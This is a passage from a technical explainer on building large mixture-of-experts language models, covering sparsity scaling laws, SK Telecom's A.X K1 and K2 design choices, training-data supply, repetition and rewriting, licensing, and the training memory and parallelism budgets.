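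A sparsity of 64 would have meant 512 experts and about 1.4 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI stopped at 48 because more experts make the infrastructure more complex, although the loss curves had not turned upward. The company doesn't seem to have pushed sparsity much further since, as Kimi K3 uses 3.7% of its parameters on each token, compared with 3.1% for Kimi K2.

### How much compute sparsity saves

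Moonshot AI compared MoE models with each other, while Tian and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group compared them with dense models. They measured efficiency leverage, which is the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute an MoE model needs to reach it. A value of 7 means the MoE model needs one-seventh of the compute.

The researchers trained more than 300 models. They first found the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data for each kind of model, because settings that suit a dense model can put an MoE at a disadvantage. They then changed one design feature at a time at budgets of up to $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. They kept the arithmetic per token fixed and added experts until each token used only 0.8% of them. The sparsest design had the lowest loss at every budget.

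Their law for efficiency leverage combines the share of experts in use $A$, the granularity $G$ and the training compute $C$:

$$\text{EL} = (A + 0.0163)^{\,1.23 \,-\, 0.0761\log_{10} C \,-\, 0.117\log_2 G \,+\, 0.0167(\log_2 G)^2}.$$

With these logarithm bases, the formula reproduces the paper's predictions. The exponent is negative at realistic budgets, so a smaller $A$ gives more leverage. The constant 0.0163 limits the gain, because shrinking $A$ hardly changes the sum once $A$ is well below 1.6%. A larger $C$ makes the exponent more negative, so the advantage of sparsity grows with the budget. For $A = 3.1\%$, $G = 12$ and $C = 10^{22}$, the leverage is 7.2.

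Tian and colleagues then tested the prediction at a larger scale. They trained an MoE called Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by less than 0.01. The MoE averaged 45.5 across the benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, although the dense model used more than seven times as much compute. The gaps were much larger on some individual benchmarks. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the MoE scored 35.7 and the dense model 48.0, while on one coding test the MoE was ahead by 16 points.

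This is good evidence for a large compute saving at that scale. For Kimi K2, the formula gives a leverage of about 14.5, but this is an extrapolation to a compute budget ten thousand times larger than those in the experiments it is based on. The formula may also overstate the saving. At $10^{21}$ FLOPs and Kimi K2's expert size, it implies that sparsity 8 needs about 2.2 times as much compute as sparsity 48, whereas Moonshot AI measured 1.69 times.

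### Why some scaling laws recommend denser models

Zhao and colleagues fitted the loss itself as a function of total parameters $N$, active parameters $N_a$ and tokens $D$. Without the corrections for the number of active and shared experts, their law is

$$L = \epsilon + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{c}{N_a^{\alpha}} + \frac{h N_a}{N}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ and the next two terms have the same form as in the Chinchilla law. The term with $c$ falls as the active parameters increase, and the one with $h$ rises with the active share. The $h$ term is included because the experiments increased $N_a$ at fixed $N$ by using fewer, larger experts, and beyond some point the router has too few experts to choose from. On the same data, the full law's average error was 0.006, compared with 0.015 or more for two earlier MoE laws.

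According to Zhao and colleagues, the loss of a one-trillion-parameter model is lowest when about 20% of its parameters are active, over six times Kimi K2's share. Their result differs from those of Moonshot AI and Tian and colleagues because they fixed the memory and let the computation grow, while the other two studies fixed the computation per token and let memory grow. A developer who already has the memory for a trillion parameters and isn't limited by computation should therefore activate more of them.

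Zhao and colleagues also tried to account for cost. They stopped raising the active share of the model once activating another 1% reduced the loss by less than a set threshold. This lowered the recommended share to 5–9%, a range that still excludes Kimi K2. The result depends on the threshold, and the models used for the fit had at most 3.4 billion parameters.

*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (Wan, Han et al., 2026) suggests that the exact ratio of total to active parameters may not matter much. Across more than 670 models, the loss was almost the same at ratios from 18 to 25. DeepSeek-V3 and A.X K2 fall in this range, and Kimi K2, at 32, is above it. But the study's models all had 288 experts with eight in use, and the ratio changed with the share of computation in the expert layers, so the result doesn't show how adding experts affects the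 loss.

Memory limits can reverse the advice. Ludziejewski and colleagues calculated the best number of experts, up to 32, for models that must fit on particular hardware. On one 80-gigabyte chip, the best choice is 16 experts for a training budget of $10^{22}$ FLOPs but a dense model for $10^{24}$. With the larger budget, the chip's memory is better filled with parameters that every token uses. On eight such chips, 16 experts are best even at $10^{24}$.

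### How SK Telecom applied the laws

SK Telecom had to turn this research into a design on a deadline. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) starts from 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 75 days, and assumes that each chip sustains $3.84 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second:

$$1{,}024 \times (75 \times 86{,}400) \times (3.84 \times 10^{14}) \approx 2.55 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

Tian and colleagues also fitted a rule for dividing a budget between model size and data. For this budget, it gives a little under 90 billion active parameters and about 4.9 trillion tokens. SK Telecom deliberately chose the MoE equivalent of overtraining, with 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, because it prioritized fast inference and knowledge over compute-optimal training. The model has 519 billion parameters in total, with 192 routed experts per layer.

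SK Telecom followed the research more closely on other settings. It took the learning rate almost unchanged from Tian and colleagues' formula. It raised the batch size from the formula's 54 million tokens to 64 million to train faster. It chose a granularity of 7, knowing that the best range was 8 to 12, because larger experts cope better with uneven routing.

A.X K2 followed with a fixed allocation of 512 newer B200 chips. SK Telecom kept 33 billion active parameters and raised the number of experts from 192 to 256, which accounts for the growth from 519 to 688 billion parameters:

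$$64 \times 2.64 \text{ billion} \approx 169 \text{ billion}.$$

The company used its compute budget to set a target for total parameters. It chose exactly 256 experts because a power of two divides evenly among chips and suits the matrix multiplication software.

Tian and colleagues' law predicts that A.X K2's 64 extra experts raise efficiency leverage by about 18% at the model's training compute. Interpolating between Moonshot AI's measurements gives about 8%. Either gain would be worth having if the memory is available. A.X K2 beat its predecessor by more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks, despite training on fewer tokens, but SK Telecom also changed the data, the attention and the normalization, so this is little evidence of how much the extra experts helped.

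### Recall, reasoning and the price of idle experts

All these laws predict loss, and a lower loss doesn't always make a model better at a given task. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained families of small MoE models on the same 125 billion tokens. They varied model width, the number of experts per layer (8 to 256) and the number of experts used per token (2 to 16).

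Adding experts steadily lowered the training loss and improved results on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved up to a point and then got worse, even as the training loss kept falling. In a separate set of models trained mostly on Python code, results on programming tests followed a similar pattern once the models had enough active parameters.

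The usual remedies, reinforcement learning on GSM8K and sampling 128 answers per problem to take the most common one, raised scores overall, but the models with too many experts still scored lower than the others.

Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning may depend more on computation per token, which extra experts don't increase. And with a fixed amount of text, adding experts leaves each one with fewer tokens to learn from. Reasoning was best at about 20 training tokens per *total* parameter, while recall kept improving at lower ratios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 21 tokens per total parameter, Kimi K2 has 15 and A.X K2 has 12.

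Despite its sparsity, A.X K2 matches or exceeds strong open-weight models in mathematics, according to SK Telecom. Its training data contained far more material on reasoning than ordinary web text does, and Nakamura and colleagues note that larger datasets may favor sparser designs. Still, a team that cares mostly about mathematics and code shouldn't choose its sparsity from loss curves alone.

Idle experts also have drawbacks when the model is in use. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares a Qwen3 MoE that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, with a dense Qwen3 model of 4 billion. The MoE took up about 70 gigabytes of memory and the dense model 17. The MoE was also slower, at 4,618 tokens per second compared with 12,767, even though it does less arithmetic per token, which shows how poorly active parameters predict speed. It solved only three more of 256 GSM8K problems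 than the dense model, but both models scored near the maximum, so the test would hardly have shown any advantage in knowledge.

Larger models face the same problem across many chips. The software sends each token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then collects the results, and chips may sit idle during the exchange. Tian and colleagues count only FLOPs, so their leverage of 7 doesn't mean training takes a seventh of the time.

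### The square-root rule

Developers often want to know what size of dense model an MoE is equivalent to. A popular rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of the two parameter counts:

$$N_{\text{dense}} \approx \sqrt{N_{\text{total}} \times N_{\text{active}}}.$$

For Kimi K2, the rule gives $\sqrt{1{,}040 \times 32.6} \approx 184$ billion parameters. Researchers sometimes build the rule into their experiments without testing it. For example, *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) multiplies the expert parameter count by the square root of the fraction in use, based on the intuition that an MoE's capacity should lie between its active and total size.

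Two direct comparisons give the rule mixed support. The early DeepSeekMoE model, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion, close to the 6.7 billion the rule gives. Ling-mini-beta matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, well above the 3.9 billion the rule gives.

Older MoE models did worse than the square-root rule predicts. *The qs Inequality* (2026) estimates that a DeepSpeed-MoE model with 1.3 billion active parameters was equivalent to a dense model 3.7 times that size. Under the rule, a multiplier of 3.7 implies only 14 times as many total parameters as active ones. The model used one of its 128 experts per token, so the actual ratio was almost certainly much higher. The same paper estimates a multiplier of only about 3 for Switch-C, which had 2,048 experts and should have had a far larger multiplier under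 the rule.

The best sparsity also depends on what the model is for. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 41 open MoE models. Total parameters explained 67% of the variation in their scores, and active parameters explained 41%. For recall, an MoE behaved roughly like a dense model with the same total number of parameters, which for Kimi K2 would be a trillion. The results of Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the equivalent dense model is much smaller for mathematics.

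The square-root rule also ignores the training budget, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the advantage of sparsity grows with compute. When a dense and a sparse model of equal performance are trained on the same number of tokens, their measure of leverage is roughly the dense model's parameter count divided by the sparse model's active parameter count. A leverage of 14.5 would therefore make Kimi K2 equivalent to a dense model of about 470 billion parameters, more than twice what the square-root rule gives. The rule is acceptable for a quick guess, but not as the basis for a large hardware purchase.

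### One trillion parameters, dense and sparse

Training a compute-optimal dense model of one trillion parameters takes $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOPs, about 40 times as many as training Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters.

 Using fewer parameters per token accounts for a factor of 31, and the shorter training run for the remaining 1.3.

The factor of 40 overstates how much compute sparsity saves, because the two models would not be equally capable. If Kimi K2 is equivalent to a dense model of between 184 and 470 billion parameters, training that dense model on the same text would take $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ to $4.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOPs. At equal quality, sparsity would then reduce training compute by a factor of between 6 and 15.

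The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the remaining gap. It predicts a loss of 1.907 for the 184-billion-parameter equivalent, 1.890 for the 470-billion one and 1.878 for the compute-optimal trillion-parameter model. The first two losses exceed the third by 0.029 and 0.012, about half and a fifth of the 0.061 that limited size and data together add to the trillion-parameter model's loss. The dense model would probably have its clearest advantage in reasoning, and little or none in factual recall.

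Training the MoE for longer could close some of the gap. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) compares MoE and dense models with the same total size and training compute, which requires the MoE to train on more tokens. This isn't practical at a trillion parameters, because an MoE with 32 billion active parameters would need 625 trillion tokens to match the dense model's training compute, about nineteen times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

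## Finding enough training data

An MoE model needs little arithmetic per token, so a team with a fixed compute budget can train on more tokens and has to find more data. SK Telecom pre-trained A.X K2 on 8.2 trillion tokens, and Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion. Marin, an open research project, used 18 trillion for its 535-billion-parameter model, and DeepSeek used 33 trillion for V4-Pro. The table compares these runs with compute-optimal dense models.

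| Model | Pre-training tokens | Active parameters | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 500 billion parameters | 10 trillion | 500 billion | 20 |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters | 20 trillion | 1 trillion | 20 |
| A.X K2 | 8.2 trillion | 33 billion | 248 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 32.6 billion | 475 |
| Marin 535B | 18 trillion | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 49 billion | 673 |

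The sparse models used roughly as much text as the dense ones would need, but 12 to 34 times as much per active parameter.

### Why sparse models want more tokens per active parameter

Extra experts reduce the loss from limited size at no cost in compute, so it pays to move some compute from active parameters to tokens. As a rough model, suppose that the experts multiply the constant $A$ in the Chinchilla formula's size term by a factor $m$ below one. The best number of active parameters is proportional to $A^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and at fixed compute the number of tokens rises as the number of active parameters falls, so

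$$\frac{D}{N_{\text{active}}} \propto m^{-2/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx m^{-2.8}$$

with the corrected constants. If the experts removed a quarter of the size term, the best ratio would rise from 20 to about 45. If they removed half, it would rise to about 140. The scaling law of Ludziejewski and colleagues shows a shift of this kind, with 2.4 times as many tokens per active parameter for an MoE with 32 experts as for a dense model.

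Each expert also trains on only a small part of the text. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of 384 experts, so the average routed expert was trained on about 320 billion of the 15.5 trillion tokens.

This still doesn't explain ratios of 475 or 673 tokens per active parameter. The rule that Tian and colleagues fitted to MoE models gives about 55 for A.X K1's budget. Most of the remaining gap comes from overtraining, which keeps the model cheap to run.

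### How much public text exists

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text for the research group Epoch AI, and later updated the figures to 2024. They used the size of Google's index as a proxy for the searchable web. Multiplying their central values gives

$$250 \text{ billion pages} \times 7{,}000 \text{ bytes per page} \div 4 \text{ bytes per token} \approx 440 \text{ trillion tokens}.$$

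The published median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion, because it comes from simulations that varied each input over a range. The 95% interval is 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, and most of this uncertainty comes from the number of pages, which could be from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

Most open datasets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, which holds an estimated 130 trillion tokens (100 to 260 trillion). Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the whole web, including private platforms and messages, holds 3,100 trillion tokens, by multiplying the number of internet users by the text each one produces.

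Much of this text is useless for training. From earlier filtering experiments, they judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much harm to the model. At the median estimates, that is 51 to 204 trillion tokens from the searchable web and 13 to 52 trillion from Common Crawl. DeepSeek's 33 trillion falls inside the Common Crawl range, so a developer planning a run of that size can't be sure that the archive alone will suffice. (The same paper forecasts that developers will use up the public stock between 2026 and 2032.)

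Private messages and social media posts could add a lot of text, but training on them would violate users' privacy, and no single company holds all of it. Paying people to write enough new text would be too expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

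### What open datasets supply

A team without its own web crawler can start from published datasets, but their stated sizes may be misleading. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) compared several English datasets built from Common Crawl and estimated how much text would remain after removing near-duplicates across the whole collection.

| Dataset | Total tokens | Unique real tokens | Synthetic tokens |
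|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 0.2 trillion | – |
| DCLM | 3.8 trillion | 1.0 trillion | – |
| Nemotron-CC | 6.3 trillion | 4.4 trillion | 1.9 trillion |

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM discard about 90% of their data to keep only the best pages. This filtering works well for short runs, but a 15-trillion-token run on DCLM alone would use each unique token about fifteen times.

Su and colleagues at Nvidia kept more text by changing the filters. They scored every page with three quality classifiers and took the highest score, so a page could be kept even if only one classifier rated it highly. They also stopped applying hand-written rules to the best pages, after finding that these rules removed 18% of the high-quality tokens.

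The Nemotron-CC paper compares models of 8 billion parameters, each trained on one trillion tokens, that differ only in the web portion of their data. The model trained on the full Nemotron-CC scored 53.0% on MMLU and the one trained on DCLM scored 53.4%, so the extra text in Nemotron-CC lowered the score only slightly. Using a smaller, high-quality subset of Nemotron-CC raised the score to 59.0%. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens, partly from Nemotron-CC, beat Llama 3.1 8B by 5 points on MMLU, but by only 0.5 points on average over ten tests.

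Nemotron-CC covers only English. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a multilingual dataset and a processing pipeline that adjusts its filters to the statistics of each language. Filters written for English can discard good text in other languages, and writing filters by hand for each language takes too much work.

A developer with a larger budget can search more widely for text. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a blog post on a Microsoft technical report, Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-written text from public, licensed and purchased sources, and used no synthetic text. That is nearly as many tokens as DeepSeek used.

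### How SK Telecom selected data for A.X K2

SK Telecom had collected about 16.2 trillion tokens of candidate text, roughly twice what its 512 chips could process in the time available, so it had to choose which half to train on and in what order.

| Source | In the pool | Unique tokens used in stage one | Unique tokens used in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 9.1 trillion | 3.68 trillion | 0.22 trillion |
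| Korean web | 1.37 trillion | 1.12 trillion | 0.06 trillion |

Most of the English web text came from a later version of Nemotron-CC, so Nvidia had already filtered it once. SK Telecom used only 40% of it in stage one and 2.4% in stage two. The company kept 82% of the Korean text in stage one, presumably because Korean text is scarcer and the model was meant to be good at Korean.

*A.X K2 Technical Report* describes how the company scored the documents:

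1. A large model labeled a sample of documents for educational value and difficulty.
2. SK Telecom trained a small classifier to imitate those labels, because running the large model on trillions of tokens would have cost too much.
3. The small classifier gave every document in the pool a score from 0 to 4 on each measure.
4. Other classifiers sorted the documents by subject, and the company set a separate quality threshold for each subject. A single threshold for everything would have favored subjects that naturally score high. The company also relaxed the threshold where a subject contained a lot of rare knowledge.

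Stage one covered 6.4 trillion tokens. The company judged quality only by educational value and sorted web pages into 26 broad topics, such as travel, finance and health. Stage two covered 1.4 trillion tokens and was much stricter. The company raised the thresholds, added the difficulty score, and sorted documents into 14 academic and professional fields. This stage used little web text and relied mainly on science, reasoning problems, text recovered from PDFs, and synthetic data. A final stage of about 0.36 trillion tokens taught the model to handle long documents.

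The order of the training data matters because the learning rate changes. SK Telecom held the rate constant through most of stage one and lowered it during stage two, so the model's weights settled while it trained on the most difficult and carefully selected text. If those documents had come at the start, training on trillions of later tokens would have weakened their effect.

A.X K2 did better than A.X K1 despite training on about 8.2 trillion tokens rather than roughly 10 trillion. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, which describes dense models, cutting the data by that much raises the loss by only about 0.003, so a modest improvement in data quality could outweigh it. SK Telecom credits better filters, more software engineering data and more examples of models using tools. The new synthetic data also came from stronger models than before. Changes to the model's design may account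 for some of the gain. SK Telecom expects that more data would have improved the model further.

### Repeating the data

A team that runs out of good text can train on the same text again. Each full pass over a dataset is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters to measure how much repeated text helps. They trained two 8.7-billion-parameter models on 178 billion tokens each, one using only fresh text and the other using four epochs of 44 billion tokens. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher.

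They replaced the token count in the Chinchilla formula with an effective count,

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right],$$

where $U$ is the number of unique tokens, $R$ is the number of passes after the first, and $R^{*}$ is a fitted constant of about 15. The formula gives the following values:

| Passes | Worth in fresh data, as a multiple of the dataset | Average value of a token |
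|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |
| Unlimited | 16 | – |

Four passes over the 4.4 trillion unique real tokens in Nemotron-CC would therefore train a model about as well as 16 trillion fresh tokens, not far short of the 20 trillion that a dense trillion-parameter model needs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarizes the 2023 results as showing that repetition does negligible harm up to about 4 passes, remains useful up to about 16, and brings no further gain after 40.

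The formula can't represent a loss that rises, though, and with enough repetition it does rise, because the model starts to memorize the text. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in runs with 44 passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead counted repeated tokens at full value and added a penalty for memorization. The simplest version of their law is

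$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left[U(1+R)\right]^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. A fuller version also allows each extra pass to add a larger penalty than the one before. Even the simple version, with only one new constant $P$, fitted the 2023 runs better than the formula Muennighoff and colleagues designed for them.

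The laws give opposite advice on how to spend extra compute when data is short. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend a smaller model and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes, and they tested this directly by training the model that each law recommended. With 500 million unique tokens and $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, the results were:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
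|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is $e^{\text{loss}}$, so the best model's loss was equivalent to a uniform choice among about 18 tokens. With unlimited text, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would have given about 410 million parameters and 8.2 billion tokens for this budget. With a sixteenth of that text, the best of the three models had more than five times as many parameters. In each of the other two tests, the best model made five passes over its training text.

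Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues borrowed from the Chinchilla experiments, which fitted their own single-pass runs poorly. With refitted constants, the older formula also favors larger models. However, Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice, at $9.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, and a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla recommendation reached a lower loss. That run was several hundred times larger than Lovelace and colleagues' runs, so the question is not yet settled.

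It's also unclear how either result carries over to a model of 500 billion parameters or more. The winning models in the 2026 tests had between 1.4 and 4.4 parameters per unique token. A dense trillion-parameter model that made four passes over 5 trillion tokens would have only 0.2. If the penalty depends on that ratio, repetition should harm the larger model much less. For an MoE model, nobody seems to have established whether the relevant count is active parameters, total parameters or something in between. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites another study in which larger models preferred slightly more repetition when the training tokens grew in proportion to the parameters. On current evidence, about four passes seems safe, and going far beyond that is risky.

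Stronger weight decay reduces the harm from repeating training data. Weight decay shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step, which discourages memorization. Lovelace and colleagues raised it to ten times the usual setting, which cut the penalty constant by about 70%. With 500 million unique tokens and $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, perplexity fell from 18.16 to 16.63. The stronger setting makes the model worse when no text is repeated, so it suits only teams that are short of data.

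Repeating text never fully makes up for a shortage of data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes runs limited by compute or model size from runs limited by data, in which the loss approaches a floor as training on the same text continues.

Repeating a small amount of excellent text may also be worse than using a larger amount of ordinary text. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* compares many passes over high-quality data with a few passes over lower-quality data and concludes that "There's no data like more data." Developers can also add code. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python into scarce English text could double the effective number of tokens, even when they tested the model only on natural language.

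### Rewriting the data

Moonshot AI tried using a language model to rewrite high-quality text so that Kimi K2 would train on the same facts in different words. The software splits a long document into short pieces, rewrites each one with the preceding text as context, and joins the results. It then checks that the new version keeps the original's meaning.

*Kimi K2* compares this with plain repetition, using an early version of the model and text from Wikipedia-style articles. It measures accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

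| Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original text, 10 passes | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version, 10 passes | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions, 1 pass each | 28.94% |

In Moonshot AI's test of factual recall, rewriting the training text ten times raised the score by 5.2 points, and a single rewrite accounted for 3.6 of them. This is only one test, but the comparison is fair because the model saw the material ten times whether it was left unchanged, rewritten once or rewritten ten times. In the real training run, the company rewrote each dataset at most twice. It rewrote mathematics documents as study notes and translated mathematical material from other languages into English.

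Su and colleagues used rewriting on a much larger scale. A 12-billion-parameter model turned 451 billion tokens of the best web text into 1.5 trillion tokens in five formats, such as question-and-answer pairs, summaries and lists of facts. It also rewrote 403 billion tokens of poor text in the style of Wikipedia to remove errors and clutter. The compute for this is easy to estimate. The model read about 2.7 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and wrote about 1.9 trillion, so

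$$2 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs},$$

or about 4% of the compute used to train Kimi K2. The real cost would be higher than this suggests, since generating text uses hardware inefficiently, but it's still cheap relative to a large training run.

A faithful rewrite can't add facts that the source lacks, and the rewriting model may introduce false ones. Su and colleagues split documents into pieces because their model tended to oversimplify longer passages and lose detail. Moonshot AI lists keeping facts accurate across different subjects, avoiding invented content and scaling the method as unsolved problems. DatologyAI, a data-curation company, reports that its rewritten web text clearly outperforms public datasets. It also stresses that rewriting is hard to do well, which it has a commercial interest in saying.

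### Generating new text

A model can also write new material rather than rewording existing documents. For A.X K2, SK Telecom used models to generate reasoning and tool-use examples from existing texts and to write explanations of chosen topics. Models can produce enough text for this purpose. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

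Generated text works best for code and mathematics, where software can check the results and developers can discard the failures before training. Villalobos and colleagues found much weaker evidence that it works for ordinary prose, which is harder to check. If each generation of models trains mainly on the previous one's output, rare words and unusual ideas gradually disappear and the text becomes more uniform, a problem researchers call model collapse. Mixing generated text with human text reduces the risk.

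Developers now face this problem even if they generate no text themselves, because the web contains a lot of machine-written text. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced and templated pages out of its web data for this reason, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. Microsoft avoided language-model output when pre-training MAI-Base-1 because it believed that abilities copied from another model are less robust in later reinforcement learning. SK Telecom and Moonshot AI evidently thought the benefits of synthetic text were worth the risk. Their models are good evidence that moderate use does no obvious damage, but not that synthetic text could replace most human text.

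### Copyright and licenses

A developer that publishes only parameters needs the right to train on its data, but if it also publishes the data, it needs the right to distribute copies, which is often harder to get. Purchased books and licensed archives are the clearest examples, since a contract that permits training may well forbid redistribution.

Open datasets come with conditions too. FineWeb2 uses the ODC-By license, which lets anyone share and adapt the collection with attribution. The license covers only the database, and most of the individual documents remain under their authors' copyright. Su and colleagues released Nemotron-CC under Common Crawl's terms of use. Nvidia later released 6.6 trillion tokens, which it described as the majority of the pre-training data for its Nemotron Nano 2 models. To download them, users must accept a data agreement and confirm that they will use the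 data only for training models, according to Nvidia's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*. A team could train on this data and publish the parameters, but shouldn't assume it may republish the text.

A team can publish a recipe for its training data instead of a full copy, giving the names and versions of the source datasets, the filtering code, and the mixture proportions. Other teams can then obtain each source under its own terms. This is less reliable than a full copy because web pages disappear and dataset owners change their terms, but it avoids redistributing other people's work.

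Publishing a dataset also exposes any personal information in it. In the data it collected itself, SK Telecom replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, but it used public datasets as released. A team that publishes its data has to be more careful, since anyone can search the files for names, private details or copyrighted passages. It should decide what to remove before training starts, because removing a document from a published dataset doesn't remove its influence from a finished model.

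## Fitting the training run to the hardware

After choosing its model and data, a team has to fit the run onto the chips it can get. No single chip has enough memory to train a model of 500 billion parameters, so the training software spreads the model over dozens or hundreds of chips, which exchange data many times in every step. Slow exchanges and broken hardware can add weeks to a run.

### Memory for training

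A finished model takes up one or two bytes per parameter. Training takes far more, because the software has to keep several other numbers for each one. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, in 16 bits, for the arithmetic | 2 |
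| Gradient (how the loss responds to this weight) | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 |

Adam, a popular optimizer, uses the two averages to decide how far to move each weight. The master copy is needed because most updates are tiny. In the common 16-bit format BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 would leave it unchanged.

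A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs

$$10^{12} \times 16 \text{ bytes} = 16 \text{ terabytes},$$

which would fill 200 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 500 billion parameters would fill 100. It makes no difference whether the model is dense or sparse, since an MoE model's idle experts need their gradients and averages too.

Newer optimizers need less memory. Storing Adam's two averages in 16 bits each, as SK Telecom did for A.X K2, saves 4 bytes per parameter. *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) stores them in 8 bits each and uses a more compact master copy. This cuts the total to 7 bytes per parameter, or 5 if the software discards each gradient as soon as it has used it. At 7 bytes, a trillion parameters would fit on 88 chips. The 5-byte version is harder to use in a large run, where a chip usually has to add up gradients from several small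 batches before it updates the parameters.

None of these figures include activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass and needs again in the backward pass. They can take up more memory than everything else. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on Nvidia's training software, gives the memory needed per chip to train DeepSeek-V3 on 256 chips in 16-bit precision:

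| Component | Gigabytes per chip |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | 36.4 |
| Master weights and optimizer averages | 32.1 |
| Activations | 131.0 |
| Total | 199.5 |

Nvidia's engineers saved 26 gigabytes by rearranging the calculation inside the experts, 42 by discarding some activations and recomputing them later, and 16 by storing others in 8 bits. Even if these savings add up in full, each GPU would still need about 115 gigabytes, and an H100 has only 80. A team with H100s would have to split the model further, recompute more, or move some data to the host computer's memory.

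Recomputing all the activations adds about a third to the arithmetic, because the model in effect runs its forward pass twice. SK Telecom did this for A.X K2 because it freed enough memory for each chip to process four sequences at a time, and the larger batches more than made up for the extra work.

### Dividing the model and the data

In data parallelism, each copy of the model processes a different part of the batch. The copies must then add up their gradients so that they all make the same update. With $N$ chips and $S$ bytes of gradients, the usual method has each chip send and receive

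$$2 \times \frac{N-1}{N} \times S \text{ bytes}.$$

Plain data parallelism saves no memory, since every chip holds a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. Rajbhandari and colleagues proposed dividing these among the chips. If each chip keeps only its share of the optimizer data and gradients, memory per chip falls by up to a factor of eight with no extra traffic between chips. If the chips divide the weights as well, 1,024 of them can hold a trillion-parameter model using 16 gigabytes on each chip. Every chip then has to fetch each layer's weights just before using them, which raises the traffic by 50%.

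This works much better for a dense model than for a sparse one. Suppose 1,024 chips train a trillion-parameter model this way, on 64 million tokens per step. Each chip fetches 2 terabytes of 16-bit weights in the forward pass, fetches them again in the backward pass, and exchanges 2 terabytes of gradients. Over a network link of 800 gigabits per second, that takes at least 60 seconds. If each chip sustains $5 \times 10^{14}$ FLOPs per second, the arithmetic takes 750 seconds for a dense model, so the transfers can run in the background. For an MoE with 32 billion active parameters, the arithmetic takes only 24 seconds, and the chips would be idle most of the time.

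Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices. To compute $y = Wx$ on two chips, the software can cut $W$ into two blocks of columns and $x$ into two matching pieces:

$$y = W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2.$$

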